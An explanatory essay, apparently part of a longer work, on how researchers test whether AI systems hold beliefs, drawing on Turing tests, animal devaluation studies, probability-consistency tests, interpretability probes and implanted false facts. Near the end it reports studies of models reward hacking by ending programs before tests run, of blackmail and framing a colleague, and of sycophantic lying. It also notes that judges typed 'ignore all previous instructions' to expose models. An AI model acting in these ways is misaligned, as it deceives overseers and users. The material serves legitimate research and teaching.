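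A tester therefore needs to exclude only alternatives that are much smaller than Block's table. One is a program with prepared replies for the most likely requests and some tricks for the rest, which is close to the hybrid Block suggested and to what companies have sold. Such a program can handle thousands of ordinary requests without a mistake, so the tester's choice of questions matters more for exposing it than the number of questions.

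## Which behavioural tests separate a script from a belief?

### Taken for a person

The Turing test is a weak test of belief because it relies on a judge's impression, and ELIZA, a scripted program, still convinces some judges that it is human.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, tested ELIZA and several language models. Each judge used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a program at the same time, and after five minutes had to pick the person. The players, 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid volunteers recruited online, took turns as judge and human partner and completed 1,023 games. Some language models received only brief instructions to seem human. Others also received a character to play, an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. In a later study with 205 online volunteers,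 every game lasted fifteen minutes. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the program as the human. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Program | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a character | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with a character | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with a character | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without one | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% | not tested |
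| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without one | 21% | not tested |

Judges mostly recognised ELIZA as a machine, and extra time seems to have helped them, since the online group had picked it as the human in 27 per cent of their five-minute games. But ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports an earlier public test in which ELIZA was judged human in 22 per cent of games, slightly more than the best result for GPT-3.5, which was 20 per cent. GPT-4 scored from 6 to 50 per cent depending on its instructions, and real people were judged human only 66 per cent of the time.

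These scores don't measure belief, because telling GPT-4.5 to use slang raised its score substantially without giving it new beliefs. Some judges who chose ELIZA as the human said it was sarcastic, or too rude to be an AI. They were comparing each partner with their own idea of how machines talk, and that idea changes as machines do. One of the reasons that most often went with a correct verdict was that the human partner didn't know something.

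Other forms of the test have the same weakness. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) gave 500 transcripts from earlier games to new judges, both people and language models. Both groups rarely took ELIZA for human, but the language models picked GPT-4 as human more often than they picked real people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), judges who took GPT-4 for a person were on average 73 per cent confident, so they weren't simply guessing.

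Several teams ran new versions of the Turing test in 2026. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed in Finnish, in an experiment that 36 people completed. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models held group discussions and judged one another, and the people still sometimes mistook models for humans. Speech may be harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified about 73 per cent of spoken dialogues correctly, while nine AI models averaged 45 per cent on the same task.

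Most of Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk, and only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Judges were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions. Jones and Bergen couldn't tell whether these tricks improved accuracy or whether skilful judges happened to use them. Learning about beliefs requires tests designed for that purpose, and psychologists have designed some for animals.

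### Rats, levers and spoiled food

A rat that presses a lever for food looks purposeful whatever makes it press, and we can't ask it what it believes. In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a strict rule that we should explain an animal's action by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action depends on both a belief about its result and a desire for that result. They defended the rule against two critics, Allen and Bekoff, in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). Heyes and Dickinson worried that people will explain almost anything by beliefs and desires, even a sunflower turning to the light, so somebody has to specify when the explanation fails.

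The standard experiment for the desire half of the rule is the devaluation test, in which an experimenter makes the result of an action unwanted and sees whether the action stops without retraining. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, described an early version:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind of food that didn't depend on pressing.
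2. Away from the lever, the experimenters made the rats ill after eating. For some rats the illness followed the lever's food, and for others it followed the free food.
3. The rats returned to the lever, which now delivered nothing.

The rats that had come to dislike the lever's food pressed less. They were no sicker than the others, so illness alone can't explain the difference. They also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing led to something nasty, because no food arrived. They had learned separately that the lever brought this food and that the food was bad, and they had to combine the two. If the sight of the lever alone had triggered pressing, their dislike of the food would not have reduced it.

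In a later design, rats learn to press two levers, one for food pellets and one for sugar solution. The experimenter then lets them have their fill of one. Ordinary rats press less only on the lever that delivered it. Rats with damage to one small region of the brain press less on both, which could come from a general loss of interest. A tester therefore has to check that the right action changes and the other doesn't.

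More training can make a rat fail a devaluation test. Adams found in 1982 that after the food was devalued, rats that had earned 100 rewards by pressing a lever pressed it less, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing, although they no longer wanted the food. Later experiments have not always reproduced this effect. The reward schedule also matters. Pressing tends to stay sensitive to the food's value if faster pressing brings more food, and it becomes a habit more easily if food is available only after an interval.

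The overtrained rat probably still remembers what the lever does, but its pressing no longer depends on that information. The devaluation test therefore tests one action at a time, and a single animal can have both habits and actions guided by beliefs. A smart speaker that handles "stop" with a fixed command and sends other requests to a language model could likewise give mixed results.

Heyes and Dickinson used another arrangement to test the belief half of their rule. A pigeon learns that a small light comes before food and begins to peck at the light. The experimenter then withholds the food whenever the pigeon pecks. The pigeon eventually stops, food follows the light again, and the pecking resumes. One bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Allen and Bekoff had suggested that an animal might go on believing that its action works because it still gets some food. Heyes and Dickinson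 replied that the pigeon resumes pecking after trials in which it got food by holding back, and that those trials should have corrected any belief that pecking brought food.

A failed test can also mislead. Dickinson and Dawson found that rats made thirsty instead of hungry adjust how hard they work for sugar solution only if they have previously drunk it while thirsty. Without that experience, they haven't learned what the solution is worth to them when thirsty. An experimenter who didn't provide it might see no change and wrongly conclude that the rats' pressing doesn't depend on a desire. Heyes and Dickinson therefore accepted that no single experiment is decisive, but insisted that repeated failures must count as some evidence.

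### Four probes for a speaker

Evolution has fitted animals to their usual surroundings, so even a fixed reaction looks sensible there. Heyes and Dickinson concluded that we can distinguish a fixed reaction from an action guided by beliefs only where the usual connections no longer hold. A scripted assistant's usual surroundings are the requests its developers planned for. Ann's speaker has so far dealt with her lamp and her alarm, and she can test it by going beyond those planned requests in four ways.

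A tester can begin with a request that combines functions in a way the designers did not foresee. Suppose her smart speaker can set alarms and read out her calendar, and she says, "Wake me an hour before my first meeting tomorrow, unless it's the one with Tom." A script not written to handle this request will probably ask "For what time?" or read out the calendar. An assistant with beliefs about her calendar would see that the first meeting is with Priya at nine and answer, "I've set an alarm for eight."

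A developer could add an intent for alarms tied to meetings, with slots for the gap and the exception, but Ann could then ask to be woken before the second meeting if Priya cancels the first. Users can easily combine conditions in new ways, so a developer who adds one intent at a time will never cover every request. A general rule that splits any such request into parts and checks each one would work better. People would still have written that rule, but the program would be closer to Levesque's pamphlet on adding than to his impossible book of totals. It would also have a little of the ability to recombine ideas that Evans thought a concept requires.

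A tester can check for inference by telling the voice assistant something no developer could have prepared for, such as "My sister Ruth has given up everything that grows underground," and asking a few minutes later, "Could I give Ruth carrot soup?" A script might read out a recipe for carrot soup, whereas a system that held the belief about Ruth would say no. It would also rule out peanuts, which grow underground, but allow tomato soup.

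ELIZA would store Ann's sentence about Ruth and might bring it back later, which a tester could mistake for an inference. Testers can avoid this problem by asking questions with right and wrong answers, provided that "yes" is right about half the time.

A longer script could store each guest's diet and check it against a table of ingredients. That would work for vegetarians and people with nut allergies, and the developer could add a column for foods that grow underground, but it wouldn't help once Ruth gave up food that travels by ship.

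Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, gave language models a simpler test of inference. They checked whether a model that agreed that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird also agreed that blackbirds have wings. Anthropic's Claude-instant-1.2 was the most coherent and the most accurate model, and size made no clear difference overall. However, a program that said "yes" to everything would score perfectly for coherence. A model may also have read about blackbirds' wings in training and not need to infer anything. Ruth's diet is a better test in both respects.

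In Ann's third test, she corrects something she told the speaker. She says that her son's concert is on Friday, asks whether she is free that evening, sets a reminder to iron his shirt the night before, and asks for the hall's address. Then she says, "I got that wrong, the concert's on Saturday." A system that held beliefs would check Saturday evening instead, move the ironing reminder to Friday, and give the same address.

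A script with a calendar would do some of this. It would change the entry for the concert and any answer that draws on it, but the reminder would probably stay on Thursday because the script had saved it separately. A developer could link the two, as a spreadsheet links cells, and nobody thinks a spreadsheet believes its figures. The correction is therefore a more reliable way to detect a machine that stores each answer separately, as Block's does, than a well-organised script. Ann will learn more if she asks about something that nobody would have linked to the concert, such as whether her mother, who flies home on Saturday morning, will miss it.

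The last probe is the closest to devaluation, because Ann's goal changes while the facts stay the same. Whenever the forecast shows rain, a routine makes the speaker announce, "Rain soon, bring in the washing." One morning, back from the beach, she says, "I'm leaving the towels out today, because I want the rain to rinse the salt off." The forecast still shows rain at three, and at half past two the scripted speaker makes its announcement. A system that held beliefs would stay quiet, or offer to tell her when the rain had stopped.

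Ann has to change how much she wants dry towels and let the speaker work out what follows, just as the rats had to work out what spoiled food meant for the lever. She must not say "cancel the reminder", since any script can have an intent for that.

A script could also pass this test if its developer stored a goal with each routine. The alarm program that weighed "seven" against "eleven" already goes further, because changing the penalties can change what it does. It uses a record of the facts and a measure of what matters to decide what to do, which is roughly what Heyes and Dickinson required, but it can do this only for a few listed actions and one kind of mistake.

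Ward and colleagues test for intentions in a similar way, but they guarantee a result instead of making it unwanted. In their example, a user says he is having a heart attack, and the model tells him to call an ambulance. If he adds that an ambulance is already on its way, a model that intended to get him one should give different advice, such as to take aspirin. They counted a model as intending to help only if it chose a helpful option at first and a different helpful option once the result was guaranteed. The test used multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 had written. The smallest models scored lowest, and the largest of that period, including GPT-4, came close to a perfect score. Here too, a script could contain a separate line for users whose ambulance is coming.

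A developer who knew the questions in advance could therefore get a script through all four probes. If she didn't know them, she would have to prepare many more responses. Suppose Ann can choose among 50 facts and 20 goals, and the right response depends on one of each. The developer then needs 50 × 20 = 1,000 responses. If the right response depends on two facts and a goal, she needs 1,225 × 20 = 24,500, because 50 facts form 1,225 pairs. A general method for applying facts to goals would be much shorter, and a program that used one would be a better candidate for having beliefs than a program with 24,500 prepared lines. So a tester should choose her questions after the developer has finished the program.

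Failing a behavioural test doesn't prove that an assistant lacks a belief, any more than it does for a rat. A man who sets off for the office on a Saturday may still know what day it is. Similarly, an assistant that announces the rain despite Ann's wishes might have a belief about the rain that this one routine doesn't use.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Ann's probes give a handful of passes and failures. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) developed a way to measure how well an assumed belief predicts a language model's answers. They start from a view close to Dennett's, that talk of beliefs is justified to the extent that it lets us predict what a system will do, though they don't claim this is the correct account of belief.

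They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in three domains:

- **Medicine.** The model reads a patient's profile from an American health survey and considers whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- **A game.** The model reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the rest, and considers whether a certain player is a werewolf.
- **Social science.** The model reads about an experiment with two conditions and considers which produced the higher average result.

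Each domain had 500 cases, and each case came with 16 separate questions about the same unknown fact. Three asked how likely the fact was to be true: as a number, as a range, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for decisions under stated conditions, with four levels of risk each described in three ways.

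For example, the model might get three versions of a question about screening a patient. In the first, the rule is to screen if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent. In the second, the model can take a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not. With a probability p of disease, the average gain is 4p − (1 − p), which is above zero when p is more than 20 per cent. In the third, missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy person. Anyone who wants only the best average result should give matching answers to all three.

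Smolin and Wilder assume that a single number lies behind all 16 answers. They call it z and interpret it as the model's degree of belief, from 0 to 1. For each yes-or-no decision, they fit this formula:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × ln(z / (1 − z))

P is the probability that the model's answer is yes. The logarithm ln turns a probability into a quantity with no upper or lower limit, which makes a straight-line relation possible. α and β are constants researchers estimate for each question from other cases. Together they fix the threshold, the degree of belief at which yes and no are equally likely. β also fixes how sharply the model's behaviour changes around the threshold, and it must be positive so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely.

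Suppose the threshold for screening is 20 per cent. If β is 1, a model with a degree of belief of 10 per cent will screen the patient 31 per cent of the time, and one with a degree of belief of 40 per cent will do so 73 per cent of the time. If β is 4, the figures are 4 and 98 per cent, which is close to a firm rule of screening only above the threshold. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models behaved more like the case where β is 4.

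Nobody can observe z directly, so Smolin and Wilder infer it. They estimate the constants from most of the cases. For each remaining case, they look at some of the answers, work out which values of z would make those answers likely, and predict the rest. If a model outputs a probability of 15 per cent and rates the disease "somewhat unlikely", they should be able to predict that it will screen at a threshold of 10 per cent but not at 20, and take the bet that gains nine points but not the one that gains four. They also use the thirteen decisions to predict the three reports of likelihood.

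The main measure of the predictions was concordance, which is how often they put two cases that received different answers in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Predictions for the most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95 in all three domains and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in those models' answers. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or making the formula nonlinear made almost no difference.

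Smolin and Wilder also ran a stricter version of the test, with more impressive results. They replaced the separate constants for each question with two shared ones, and measured each belief against the threshold stated in the instructions. They estimated these constants from two of the domains and predicted decisions in the third, and did the same with the three ways of describing a risk. For the best models, the predictions stayed accurate even when both the domain and the description were new. Someone who had watched such a model bet on werewolves could predict fairly well which patients it would screen at a stated threshold.

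In the best models, the stated probability alone provided more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the answers together. But a belief measured this way can change. When Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about a case several times before answering, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to write.

Smolin and Wilder dropped every case in which a model failed to give a readable answer to all 16 questions. This removed very few of the strongest models' cases but 37 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases, so its result there describes only the cases in which it answered every question readably. They also acknowledge that the test is narrow, since it covers only single decisions about a fact with two possible values. They grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models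 have beliefs, and they warn against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence as people do.

### Sixty per cent sure, and refusing the bet

Other researchers have found language models much less coherent. Smolin and Wilder cite Pal and colleagues (2025), who report that models' stated confidence doesn't match their actions, and Chen and colleagues (2026) for evidence that models' stated probabilities break the rules of probability. Yamin and colleagues (2026), who also wrote about agents that say one thing and do another, supplied two of the conditions in Smolin and Wilder's own test. First, a belief should contain all the information about the outcome that goes into a decision. Second, in yes-or-no decisions, a stronger belief should never make the matching action less likely.

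Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Suppose a model says an event is 60 per cent likely, then refuses a bet that would gain two points if the event happens and lose one if it doesn't. The bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.8 points on average, so the refusal doesn't fit the stated probability. But if the model regularly takes such bets once its stated probability passes 70 per cent, we can still predict the refusal from that probability. The model's words and actions depend on the same thing, with a consistent offset between them.

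Smolin and Wilder found this pattern in weaker models, which often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision worded differently. The effect mostly disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder also point out that people are inconsistent in similar ways, and we still credit them with beliefs.

However, this defence makes the main test easier to pass, because a formula with separate constants for each question can treat many apparent contradictions as odd thresholds. The version with shared constants allows far less of this, so it gives better evidence of coherence, and only the most capable models do well on it. It seems that something like a degree of belief affects weaker models' answers, but that a single stated probability is a poor guide to what they will do.

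### A calculator that would pass

A simple risk calculator for kidney disease could add points for age, diabetes and high blood pressure, convert the total into a probability, and store the result, say 15 per cent. Its developer could write a reply for each of the 16 questions. One reply would print the number, another would convert it to "somewhat unlikely", and the rest would compare it with a threshold. A similar calculator could store a score for each Werewolf player or experiment.

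These calculators would do very well on Smolin and Wilder's method. Their decisions would follow almost perfectly from their stated probabilities, with no random variation and no difference between a bet and a screening rule. An observer who had learned the pattern from patients could predict a calculator's votes against werewolves. A calculator would be just as coherent if its scores were no good, for example if it took its probability from the last two digits of a patient's phone number.

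All 16 questions concern one probability, so the method measures how well a system's answers fit together, not how many different things it can do with what it believes. A doctor's belief that a patient probably has kidney disease would also affect which drugs she avoided prescribing, what she told his family, and how surprised she was by a normal blood test. The calculator's 15 per cent leads only to 16 prepared replies, so the calculator is lower on Sterelny's scale than the result alone would suggest.

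The same result can still be stronger evidence when it comes from a language model. The calculator's answers agree because its developer derived them all from one stored score, so we learn nothing new from their agreement. Nobody wrote such a score into GPT-5.6 Terra, which could have answered each question from separate associations with words like "bet" and "screen", as the weaker models' results suggest they partly do. However, the model also had to write out its reasoning before answering each question. A capable model could estimate a probability in its written reasoning each time and compare it with the stated threshold. Its answers would then agree because its estimates were similar, and it wouldn't need to hold any lasting opinion about the patient between questions.

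Ann's probes could add some of the missing breadth. A tester could tell the system that the clinic had mixed up the patient's age with his father's, and see which answers changed. She could add that he was screened last week, which leaves the disease as likely as before but removes most of the reason to screen him again. Or she could ask whether his tiredness now needs another explanation. The calculator would need new code for each of these probes. If a language model's answers to them also followed from the degree of belief that predicts its bets, those answers would be much harder to explain by a single score and a set of prepared replies.

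## What does looking inside the system add?

An engineer who read the code of Ann's speaker could see within minutes why it told her to bring in the washing when she wanted the rain on her towels. No line in the routine refers to what she wants. From the same few lines, the engineer could also work out what the speaker would do in the future, which no number of outside tests could fully settle.

A language model has no such lines to read. Its developers can inspect all its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, but these aren't labeled. Text goes in as tokens (words or parts of words), and the network turns each token into a long list of numbers called activations. It then updates these lists in a series of layers, where each token's list can take in information from earlier tokens. The network uses the last token's list in the final layer to compute a probability for every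 possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that researchers who study language models are in an unusual position. They can read and alter every activation, and they can restart the model from exactly the same state as often as they like, which nobody can do with a rat. But they don't know what overall method the model's arithmetic carries out.

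### Stored text or a picture of the board

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a language model would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of stimulus and response to reply coherently to unfamiliar remarks. No table could hold every conversation, but a network might still produce many of its replies from stored text. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts that language models sometimes do this. Kiyomaru and colleagues (2024), whom Yetman cites, found more memorisation in larger models and for text that appears often in the training data.

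Yetman's main evidence that memorisation can't explain everything comes from the board game Othello, in which players place discs and flip any opposing discs they trap. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT-type network on millions of games, written as lists of moves such as "A4, E6, B3", without giving it the rules or a board. When asked to continue a game, it produced a legal move up to 99.99 per cent of the time. The researchers then retrained it on games that left out a quarter of the game tree, the branching set of all possible games, and tested it on ordinary games. It still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time, although many of the positions had not appeared in its training games.

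Patel and Pavlick (2022) ran a similar check on an ordinary pre-trained model, using colours. They showed it sixty examples that paired a colour's numerical code with its name, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three likeliest answers 34 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent when the pairings were random. The real codes might have been in the model's training data, so Patel and Pavlick also shifted all the pairings together, which made each one wrong but kept the distances between colours. The model scored 36 per cent. Memorised pairs can't easily explain that score, but the right name was still missing from the model's top three answers almost two-thirds of the time.

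One could reply that the network stores replies loosely, under features that inputs share. A crude translator that had stored "kitten" with the French *chaton* might also translate "kitty" as *chaton*, because the two English words share several pairs of letters. Yetman answers that such a translator already represents which letter pairs a word contains. That seems right, but Ann's lamp entry is a representation too, so finding representations in a language model doesn't by itself separate it from a script. What the representations are about and how widely the model uses them matter more.

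Good play does not prove that the Othello network keeps track of the board. Yetman compares the network with Maha, a driver who collects her children from school by a route she has never taken. She may have a map in her head, but she may also have tried every street, or turned right at every corner in a town where that happens to work. McCoy and colleagues (2019) found that the language model BERT used a shortcut of this kind. When tested on whether one sentence implied a second, it tended to answer yes if the second used only words from the first. Researchers therefore had to look inside the Othello network to find out whether it has a map of the board.

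### Finding information with a probe

A probe is a small separate model trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations. To build one for a square of the Othello board, researchers

1. run the network on many games and save its activations at one layer;
2. label each saved list with what was on the square at that point, which they can work out from the moves;
3. train the probe to predict the label from the list alone, without the moves;
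4. test it on games that they kept back.

The simplest useful probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a number of its own, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of multipliers, w·h is the sum of each activation times its multiplier, and b is a constant. Suppose there were only two activations, 2 and 1, with multipliers 1.5 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. The total would be 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the probe would give a probability of 0.82 that the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. In real networks, each list has thousands of numbers.

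Whether a probe succeeds can depend on how researchers label what it is trained to find. Li and colleagues labelled the squares of the board black, white or empty, and needed probes more complicated than linear ones to read them. Nanda and colleagues (2023) relabelled the same squares "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, and a linear probe worked. Linear probes had failed with the first labels even though the information was there, so a failed probe is poor evidence that the information is missing.

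A successful probe can also mislead. If it is powerful enough, it may compute something from the activations that the network itself never computes. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, where you can probably follow clues that a child can follow but may get stuck on clues that a clever friend can follow. Researchers therefore prefer small, simple probes.

Even a simple probe shows only that a network's activations contain the information. A street map of Toronto carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, which a chemist could recover, but drivers don't use it to navigate. Similarly, a network's activations may carry information that doesn't affect its output. Most of what a network receives leaves some trace in its activations, so detecting a trace of information about rain doesn't show that the network has a belief about rain.

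### Changing the state

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information the probe found. The researchers run the network and record its output, run it again on the same input while altering the activations that seem to carry the information, and compare the two outputs. In the example with two activations, changing the 2 to 0 would make the total −1.5 and lower the probe's probability from 0.82 to 0.18, so its reading would switch from "mine" to "yours". Arithmetic guarantees that switch, so the researchers check whether the network's next move also changes to match.

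Nanda and colleagues switched a square's disc from "yours" to "mine" inside the Othello network, without changing the list of moves it was given, and the network then predicted moves that suited the altered board. This is much better evidence than the probe alone, because the change in behaviour matched what the state was supposed to represent. If the switch had only made the network play badly, the researchers might just have damaged it.

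They also found that late in a game, the network often settled on a move before it had computed the board position. By then almost every empty square is a legal move, so the network can do well without knowing the position. As with the overtrained rat and its lever, a system can have a representation and still not need it for a particular answer.

The same kind of intervention on a scripted system takes one command, such as one that overwrites a lamp's entry in Home Assistant. The owner already knows which entry to change and can read every line of code that uses it. With a language model, researchers have to find out by experiment which internal state to change and how the rest of the model uses it.

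Some interventions are hard to interpret. If a network stores the same information in two places, altering one copy may not change what the network does, even if it uses that copy. One set of activations can also carry several kinds of information, so altering it may disturb more than researchers intended. They can check for this by testing whether probes for other information still work afterwards.

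Templeton and colleagues (2024) applied such methods to a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They found a pattern of activity associated with the Golden Gate Bridge and held it at ten times its original strength. The model then brought up the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and even identified itself as the bridge. This shows that the pattern affects what the model writes, but it doesn't show that the pattern is a belief. To find beliefs, researchers need to know what kind of state to look for.

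### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein look for a state that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model uses to decide what to write. They propose four conditions for calling such a state belief-like. Each can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and a state can fail any one of them:

- Accuracy. The state should mostly be right on settled matters that the model has had every chance to learn. A state that responded in the same way to "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain", because both are about geography, would fail.
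- Coherence. The state should treat sentences that mean the same thing alike, and should work for combinations of sentences. A state that marked "Seven is larger than two" as true and "Two is smaller than seven" as false would fail.
- Uniformity. Researchers should be able to read the state in the same way whatever the subject. A state that marked truths about numbers but not truths about cities would fail.
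- Use. The model should rely on the state in producing its output. Suppose researchers altered the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it read "false", and the model went on recommending an umbrella for the rain. The state would fail, unless the model had a second copy.

Accuracy and coherence together are not enough to identify which internal state tracks truth. Researchers can test accuracy only on sentences whose truth nobody seriously disputes, and among those sentences, the true ones are also the ones that most Westerners believe and that are easy to verify online. A state that tracked either of these properties instead of truth could pass both tests, but it would diverge from truth on the questions where people most want to know what the model believes.

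Uniformity is the condition least grounded in philosophy. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic because it keeps the state useful to the people who measure it. They allow that better methods could reveal a uniformity that simple probes miss. A model that tracked truth piecemeal might have beliefs in some sense without a single state for them.

Ann's lamp entry does quite well on accuracy, because it is usually right, and on use, because changing it changes what the speaker does. But it fails the second half of coherence, because the speaker cannot represent that either the lamp is on or the door is open unless somebody programs it to. A language model accepts any combination of sentences that a person can type, but we need experiments to find out whether it has one state that tracks their truth.

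### What truth probes have found

Early attempts to detect truth inside language models worked less well than they first seemed to. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using only a language model's activations, and reported high accuracy. Their statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but none with "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements in their own experiments, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. Some training on other negated sentences didn't solve the problem. The probes had picked up some feature that matched truth in the original statements but not in the negated ones.

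Later work suggests that the answer depends on where in the network one looks. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain factual statements were nearly perfect on such statements from the fourth layer onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 they gave the wrong label to almost every negated statement. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement. One natural explanation is that the early layers encode the association between "Paris" and "France", and only later layers process the "not". If so, a probe in an early layer detects something like Stich's subdoxastic states, which contribute to beliefs without being beliefs.

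The choice of model may matter too. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that failure on negated sentences depends more on the language model than on the probe. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), negation had no effect on the scores of either linear or more complicated probes, but scores tended to fall when rewording made a statement less like text the model would predict. The fall was steepest in Llama 3.1 70B, while the smallest Gemma model showed no clear decline. An internal state that marks a familiar sentence as true but fails to do so when the sentence is rephrased does badly on coherence, even if it handles negation perfectly.

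The evidence for uniformity is somewhat better. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on five types of truth, such as truths by definition, truths about the world and truths within a story. Probes trained on one type mostly worked on the others, but they failed on two kinds of lying, including sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they seem to want to hear. A probe trained on every type at once did well on all of them, so some general marker of truth exists alongside narrower ones. But in a voice assistant, a probe would be most useful for detecting sycophancy, since an answer that pleases Ann gives her no reason to doubt it.

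### Facts put there by training

Truth probes start with what a model has already learned. Another approach is to give a model a false fact and see whether it comes to work like a belief. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 false claims. Some were plausible news items from after the model's training data ended, some were false but conceivable earlier events, some were technical errors, and some were absurd, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

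One study compared three ways of implanting a claim in Llama 3.3 70B: asserting it persuasively in the prompt, altering particular weights directly, and training the model further. The training data were 40,000 documents written by another model, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The documents included news articles, textbooks and academic papers from an imaginary world in which the claim was true.

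One claim was that cakes bake at 450 °F rather than 350. A model that had only learned to repeat this sentence might still write a sensible recipe. Slocum and colleagues therefore asked the trained model to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. They then challenged the claim by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asking it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and having a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

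Editing the weights directly worked poorly throughout. The prompted model used its claims in recipes and estimates but often gave them up under pressure. The model trained on documents mostly kept its claims and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent of them. Absurd claims were the exception. A model trained to accept the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but correctly identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

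Internal readings didn't always match this behaviour. Ordinary truth probes marked most of the implanted claims as true, and the facts they replaced as false, in both the prompted and the trained model. Yet the prompted model was the one that backed down, so a probe reading of "true" didn't predict whether a model would stand by the claim.

Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained a linear probe on 59 of the 60 subjects to tell true from false in the remaining one. The probe caught most of the false claims. It missed all the invented recent news and three of the five false earlier events, so the probe could not distinguish these from things the model had learned in the ordinary way. Where the probe succeeded, it may have detected something other than disbelief. For example,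 the invented documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do, which could leave a trace in the activations.

Claims that pass every test of this kind can still fail to act as beliefs when the model learns something new. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task, for instance by ending a program before the tests run. Models that learn to do this often start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Earlier research found that a short statement in the training prompt, saying that hacking is acceptable in that setting, prevents this wider misbehavior. Jose and Stastny tried to implant the same idea before the model learned to hack, using about 56,000 documents describing reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses.

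They succeeded by the usual tests, as the model approved of reward hacking, applied the idea in related tasks and defended it in debate. They then trained it on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, and it learned to hack. On a combined measure of misbehaviour, which included blackmail and framing a colleague, the model scored 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs. Models that had never seen the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36 after learning to hack, so the documents seem to have increased misbehaviour. By contrast, the short statement in the prompt kept misbehaviour close to the level of models that never learned to hack.

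A person who sincerely came to think a practice was harmless wouldn't normally conclude that he was a villain when he caught himself doing it. The implanted claim affected what the model said about hacking but not what it later learned from hacking. When the documents linked hacking to particular ethical views, a link the model didn't already have, later training did bring out those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association more reliably than override one. On Schwitzgebel's account, the model would be somewhere between believing that hacking is acceptable and not believing it.

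Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model, Qwen3-8B, to accept any claim they put in a marked place in its prompt. They counted an answer as showing belief only if it relied on the claim without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions about claims the model hadn't met in training, the rate of such answers was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 other claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The original model often went along with the claims but named the prompt as its source, so those answers didn't count. Naming the source isn't obviously a sign of disbelief, since a person can say "according to the forecast" and believe the forecast.

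Researchers used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they point towards, to count how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up. When the prompt contained a false claim, these words appeared far more often in the original model than in the trained one, where they were about as rare as for true statements. However, the trained model still abandoned the claim under questioning more often than models trained on documents about that one claim. The low count is also weaker evidence of belief than it seems, because training a model simply to go along with the prompt could produce the same result.

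Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for using a claim without citing the prompt. The score rose, but they warn that training on a measure makes the measure harder to trust. Similarly, if a company trained its assistant to sound convinced, sounding convinced would be harder to trust as evidence of belief.

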